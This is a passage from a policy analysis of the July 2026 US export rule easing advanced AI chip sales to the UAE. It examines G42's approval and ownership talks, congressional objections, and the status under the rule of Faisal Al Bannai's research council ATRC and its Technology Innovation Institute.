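That claim is too strong. BIS did not define "U.S. companies" in the rule, so nobody outside the government knows whether the term means majority ownership, an American headquarters or something else. BIS can also amend its list at any time. A sale to one of the eight American companies already on the list might work best for G42, since their approval covers subsidiaries and does not expire. On a plain reading, it would also give G42 the STA exception, which it now lacks.

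American ownership would give US authorities more power over G42's accounts, contracts and staff. It would not necessarily remove Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman or stop Emirati intelligence from being a customer. A buyer would need to settle both points in the terms of the sale, and neither has appeared in reports of the talks.

### What Washington gained

The UAE gave "no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia" in return for the July rule, according to Just Security. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, but the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments.

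In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change by crediting the UAE with effective export controls of its own. Its press release the same day, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war started, according to the Wall Street Journal. Washington may have had good reason to reward a wartime ally, but the UAE's help against Iran isn't evidence of whether G42 will keep chips from China.

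The UAE is also the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls on sensitive goods, the journalist Karen Freifeld reported. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised this in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Citing Politico, she wrote that the administration had overruled career staff who warned that China might obtain the technology. She also wrote that G42 had gained "other sensitive U.S. technology" besides chips, which overstates what G42's entry in Supplement No. 8 covers.

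Two weeks later, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick to ask what specific changes in Emirati conduct had persuaded him (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls. A good answer would strengthen the administration's case more than anything it has published so far.

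G42 and its partners defend the rule as a reward for work already done. G42 said the decision reflected "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations". Talal Al Kaissi, now Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Andrew Feldman heads Cerebras, which has G42 as a customer and investor. He told Eastland and King that it was good policy to keep supportive countries "within our technology ecosystem".

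Supporters of conditional supply have a point about the past. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and accepted Microsoft's terms before it received large numbers of chips, and it might have done neither if Washington had refused to sell. The missile report, if true, concerns a transfer that US intelligence learned of in 2022, before any of these conditions existed.

The defence is weaker for future sales, because the security conditions on earlier shipments were attached to export licences, which G42 no longer needs for new ones. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Trump and Biden administrations now at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that the UAE would become a "backdoor for China" and that the sales would worsen the chip shortage in the United States. Just Security added that the rule had removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those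 limits were also licence conditions.

BIS has since repaired some of that damage with its November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies. If that requirement counts as an end-use control, it applies to G42 even though G42 is on the approved list. But it addresses only one danger, and BIS did not include the monitoring plan or a ban on surveillance in Supplement No. 8.

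CSIS had warned that selling the technology "without ongoing oversight" would not be enough, so someone can support conditional supply and still oppose the July rule. The rule's main remaining condition on G42 is the April deadline. The ownership talks suggest that the deadline gives Washington leverage, which officials could use to make the monitoring compulsory before they renew the approval. So far they have publicly tied renewal to G42 becoming an American company, not to any particular security measure.

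## Al Bannai's research council and the limits of the evidence

Faisal Al Bannai, who founded DarkMatter, now runs the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the state body that plans and funds technology research for Abu Dhabi. ATRC controls an AI laboratory, owns part of an American software company and works with Amazon. If American officials or companies held DarkMatter's history against its founder, it would probably show in their dealings with ATRC.

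### What ATRC is and what Al Bannai does there

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then ruler of Abu Dhabi, created ATRC by a law of 20 May 2020, printed in *The Official Gazette* (Government of Abu Dhabi, 2020). The council proposes research policy, runs state-funded programmes, awards grants and can set up companies. It reports every three months to the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, and receives an annual budget from the government.

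On the same day, Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince and now the UAE's president, appointed Al Bannai secretary general. Al Bannai was already chief executive of Abu Dhabi's state defence group, according to EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General of Abu Dhabi's* (2020). Reuters had exposed Project Raven the year before, so the scandal did not end his career in government.

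Under the law, the secretary general manages the council's daily work, drafts its plans and budget, hires experts and represents it in court and in dealings with outsiders. He also sits on the board, but cannot approve the plans or budget alone. The board approves them, subject to the Executive Council. Its chairman is Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's son and now crown prince.

Al Bannai is also "Adviser to the UAE President for Strategic Research and Advanced Technology Affairs". He held that title when he presented ATRC's five-year budget proposal to the board, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting*. The title suggests that he has access to the president, but it doesn't show what powers, if any, come with the job.

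He very probably still holds both posts. Computer Weekly's *Opaque acquires Abu Dhabi cryptographic AI tech from TII* listed both titles for him in May 2026. Two months later, Emarat Al Youm's *الإمارات تعلن انضمامها للمرة الأولى إلى مجلس العلوم الدولي «ISC»* (2026) still listed him as secretary general. It reported that the UAE had joined the International Science Council with ATRC as its national representative.

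### The Falcon models and AI71

ATRC's applied research arm is the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). Its ten research centres work on subjects including AI, cryptography, quantum technology, directed energy, propulsion and space. TII is best known for Falcon, a family of AI models that anyone can download.

The 2026 Falcon models are small. Falcon H1R 7B, released in January, has 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026), it scored 88.1 percent on AIME-24, a set of competition mathematics problems, while a ServiceNow model with 15 billion parameters scored 86.2 percent. In May TII (2026) announced Falcon Perception, a model of about 600 million parameters that finds and outlines objects in a picture that match a written description. It matched Meta's SAM3 model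 on one test of this skill.

TII compared both models mainly with other open models rather than with the strongest commercial systems. Al Bannai has presented the models' small size as a choice. "AI leadership is not about scale for the sake of scale," he said in May 2025, according to Aletihad's *UAE unveils most advanced Arabic-language model* (2025). That month the UAE reached its preliminary chip agreement with Washington, so other parts of the Emirati leadership clearly wanted scale.

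TII differs from G42 because its models are small and open. Small models need far fewer chips. Anyone can download Falcon, including Chinese companies, so it would make no sense to accuse TII of leaking it to them. Concerns about diversion would apply to the American hardware TII uses and to any research it keeps private.

AI71 sells products built on Falcon to businesses and governments. ATRC launched the company in November 2023 and planned to bring it to market through VentureOne, the council's commercial arm, according to Cabral's *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company in push to become a global* (2023).

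### The overlap with G42

ATRC and G42 are separate organisations, but their leaders have met. Abu Dhabi set up an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in 2024 to make policy on AI investment and research. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, also chairs the council and was still doing so in October 2026, according to Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026). Al Bannai and Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, both attended a meeting at which members heard about ATRC's projects, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In the presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed*.

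Xiao once ran Pegasus, a subsidiary of the company Al Bannai founded. Both men now serve on the same government body, under the official who oversees Emirati intelligence.

A G42 executive has also sat on ATRC's board. An April 2024 version of ATRC's *Executive Board* page lists Mansoor Al Mansoori, who was then both G42's group chief operating officer and chairman of Abu Dhabi's health department. He may have held the seat because of either role, and he may have left the board since.

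These links make it harder to treat ATRC as wholly independent of G42, but they are not evidence that the two share chips, staff or data. Abu Dhabi has a small governing elite, and the heads of its sovereign wealth funds and national oil company sit on the same boards.

### How American companies deal with ATRC

In May 2025 Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), agreed to work with TII and AI71. AWS already offered several Falcon models and was about to add the latest ones, according to Amazon (2025). AI71 would get early access to AWS technology and help training its staff. AWS and TII also planned joint research on cryptography, including fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Nvidia has set up a joint laboratory for AI and robotics with TII, according to a headline on the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute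 (TII)* page.

The deal with OPAQUE went further, because an American company bought Emirati security technology to put in its own product. OPAQUE, a San Francisco company that grew out of a lab at the University of California, Berkeley, sells software that lets businesses run AI on sensitive data without exposing it. In May 2026 it bought the intellectual property for two TII technologies. One lets OPAQUE's customers train models on encrypted data, and the other adds another layer of data protection. OPAQUE also licensed TII's cryptographic libraries, including algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, according to EnterpriseAM's *TII sells cryptographic tech to Opaque*.

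Al Bannai said the deal reflected the UAE's aim to "produce foundational technology that the world adopts". Computer Weekly reported that the companies called the deal the first time an American technology company had acquired Emirati cryptographic AI and deployed it at scale.

The sale is weaker evidence of American trust than it sounds, because OPAQUE was buying technology from one of its own investors. Three months earlier, ATRC had joined a $24 million funding round that valued OPAQUE at about $300 million, according to OPAQUE (2026). TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, spoke then of being "both an investor and a partner". A TII researcher told EnterpriseAM that the institute also acquired a stake in OPAQUE as part of the sale, so OPAQUE may have paid partly in shares.

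Still, OPAQUE staked its reputation on the technology. Its customers, including ServiceNow and the AI company Anthropic, need to believe that nobody can see their data, so a hidden weakness in the code could ruin the company. OPAQUE had an obvious reason to check for one, since the seller was an institute under DarkMatter's founder, and it should be able to inspect the code because it bought the intellectual property outright.

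Neither Computer Weekly nor EnterpriseAM mentioned DarkMatter in reporting the sale. The companies may have examined Al Bannai's past and decided it did not matter, or they may never have considered it. The companies' announcements were promotional, so the omission of DarkMatter from them is weak evidence for either possibility.

TII also used to have paid representation in the United States. APCO Worldwide (2024), a public affairs firm, told the Justice Department that it had stopped acting for the institute on 31 May 2024. The firm had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who represent certain foreign interests to disclose that work. Such registration is routine and does not imply that Washington regarded TII as a threat.

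### Whether DarkMatter's history has followed its founder

In his 2024 letter, Mike Gallagher used DarkMatter's history against Xiao but did not name ATRC or Al Bannai, who founded DarkMatter. This is most likely because Gallagher was writing about China, and his evidence on China concerned Xiao and G42. The State Department also did not name Al Bannai in its case against DarkMatter's American staff.

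A handful of documents cannot rule out that a US official has raised Al Bannai's past. The Commerce Department does not usually publish export licence refusals, and intelligence agencies would keep any assessment of him secret. He could also have come up in talks that neither government has described.

His council still works on the state's cybersecurity. ATRC is helping the UAE Cyber Security Council move the country to encryption that quantum computers can't break, according to another headline on the Abu Dhabi Media Office page. This work is defensive, unlike hacking activists' phones. But new recruits to Project Raven were also told at first that their job was defensive, so an American official might reasonably want to know more about what the work involves.

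### ATRC under the July 2026 rule

Al Bannai's past may or may not matter in practice under the export rule of July 2026. BIS approved UAE government agencies as buyers of advanced chips, but not state-owned corporations, contractors or grantees. In its Federal Register notice, BIS did not define "government agency" or mention ATRC, TII or AI71.

ATRC looks like a government agency in most respects. A ruler created it by law, the state funds it, and Abu Dhabi's financial and personnel rules for government bodies apply to it. The law also allows it to delegate powers to "any other government entity", which implies that it is one. It has its own legal personality and can found companies, but the same is true of many public bodies.

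A more serious doubt arises because ATRC belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, one of the UAE's seven emirates, and not to the federal government. The law that created ATRC defines "Government" as the government of Abu Dhabi and "State" as the UAE. BIS approved "Government agencies of the UAE", and its only examples, the defence ministry and the armed forces, are federal. BIS may well have meant to include the emirates' governments, though it did not say so.

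If ATRC counts as a UAE agency, it has wider access than G42, with no stated expiry date. It also needs no approval of its own, so no American official would have to look at who runs it. BIS could still restrict it later through the Entity List or its rules on dangerous end uses.

If ATRC does not count, it can seek a licence for each purchase or ask BIS to add it to Supplement No. 8, by the same procedure G42 would use to keep its place there. For companies that want to use STA, the broad licence exception, BIS will weigh US security and foreign policy interests, including "the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record". ATRC dates only from 2020, so officials who read "track record" narrowly could exclude DarkMatter from their assessment. But the test of US security interests is broad enough for them to consider Al Bannai's career as well.

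The case for treating TII as an agency is weaker. APCO Worldwide gave TII's legal name as "Technology Innovation Institute - Sole Proprietorship LLC", meaning a limited liability company with one owner. If that owner is ATRC or another state body, as seems likely, TII is probably a state-owned corporation without automatic approval. Even with a different owner, TII could be excluded as a grantee if ATRC funds its research through grants.

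TII could not use ATRC's approval either, because every end user must qualify. ATRC therefore could not import chips without a licence and hand them to TII's researchers. It could pay for chips that went to an approved company, since the purchaser does not have to be on the list.

Neither ATRC nor the government has made clear whether AI71 is a department of the council or a separate state-owned company. The government calls it "part of" ATRC on the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *AI71* page. If AI71 is a department, it has the same status as ATRC, but if it is a separate company, it is excluded. Exclusion is more likely, because Cabral described AI71 as a company and it sells commercial products.

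Under the rule, the council could therefore buy chips freely, while the institute that trains its models would need a licence. But exclusion would probably not stop TII from training Falcon, because the institute can rent computing power. In Amazon's announcement, an AWS executive said the Falcon models were "trained on AWS infrastructure". Amazon is on the approved list, and BIS wrote its November 2026 restriction on remote computing for companies headquartered in China, not the UAE.

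Some benefits of the rule apply whatever the legal status of ATRC or TII. When BIS removed the UAE from its group of countries of missile concern, it lifted special licence requirements on goods meant for rockets or drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, along with related limits on how Americans can support missile work there. Many of these goods still need a licence or a licence exception. TII has centres for propulsion and for autonomous robotics, though that does not show that it works on missiles.
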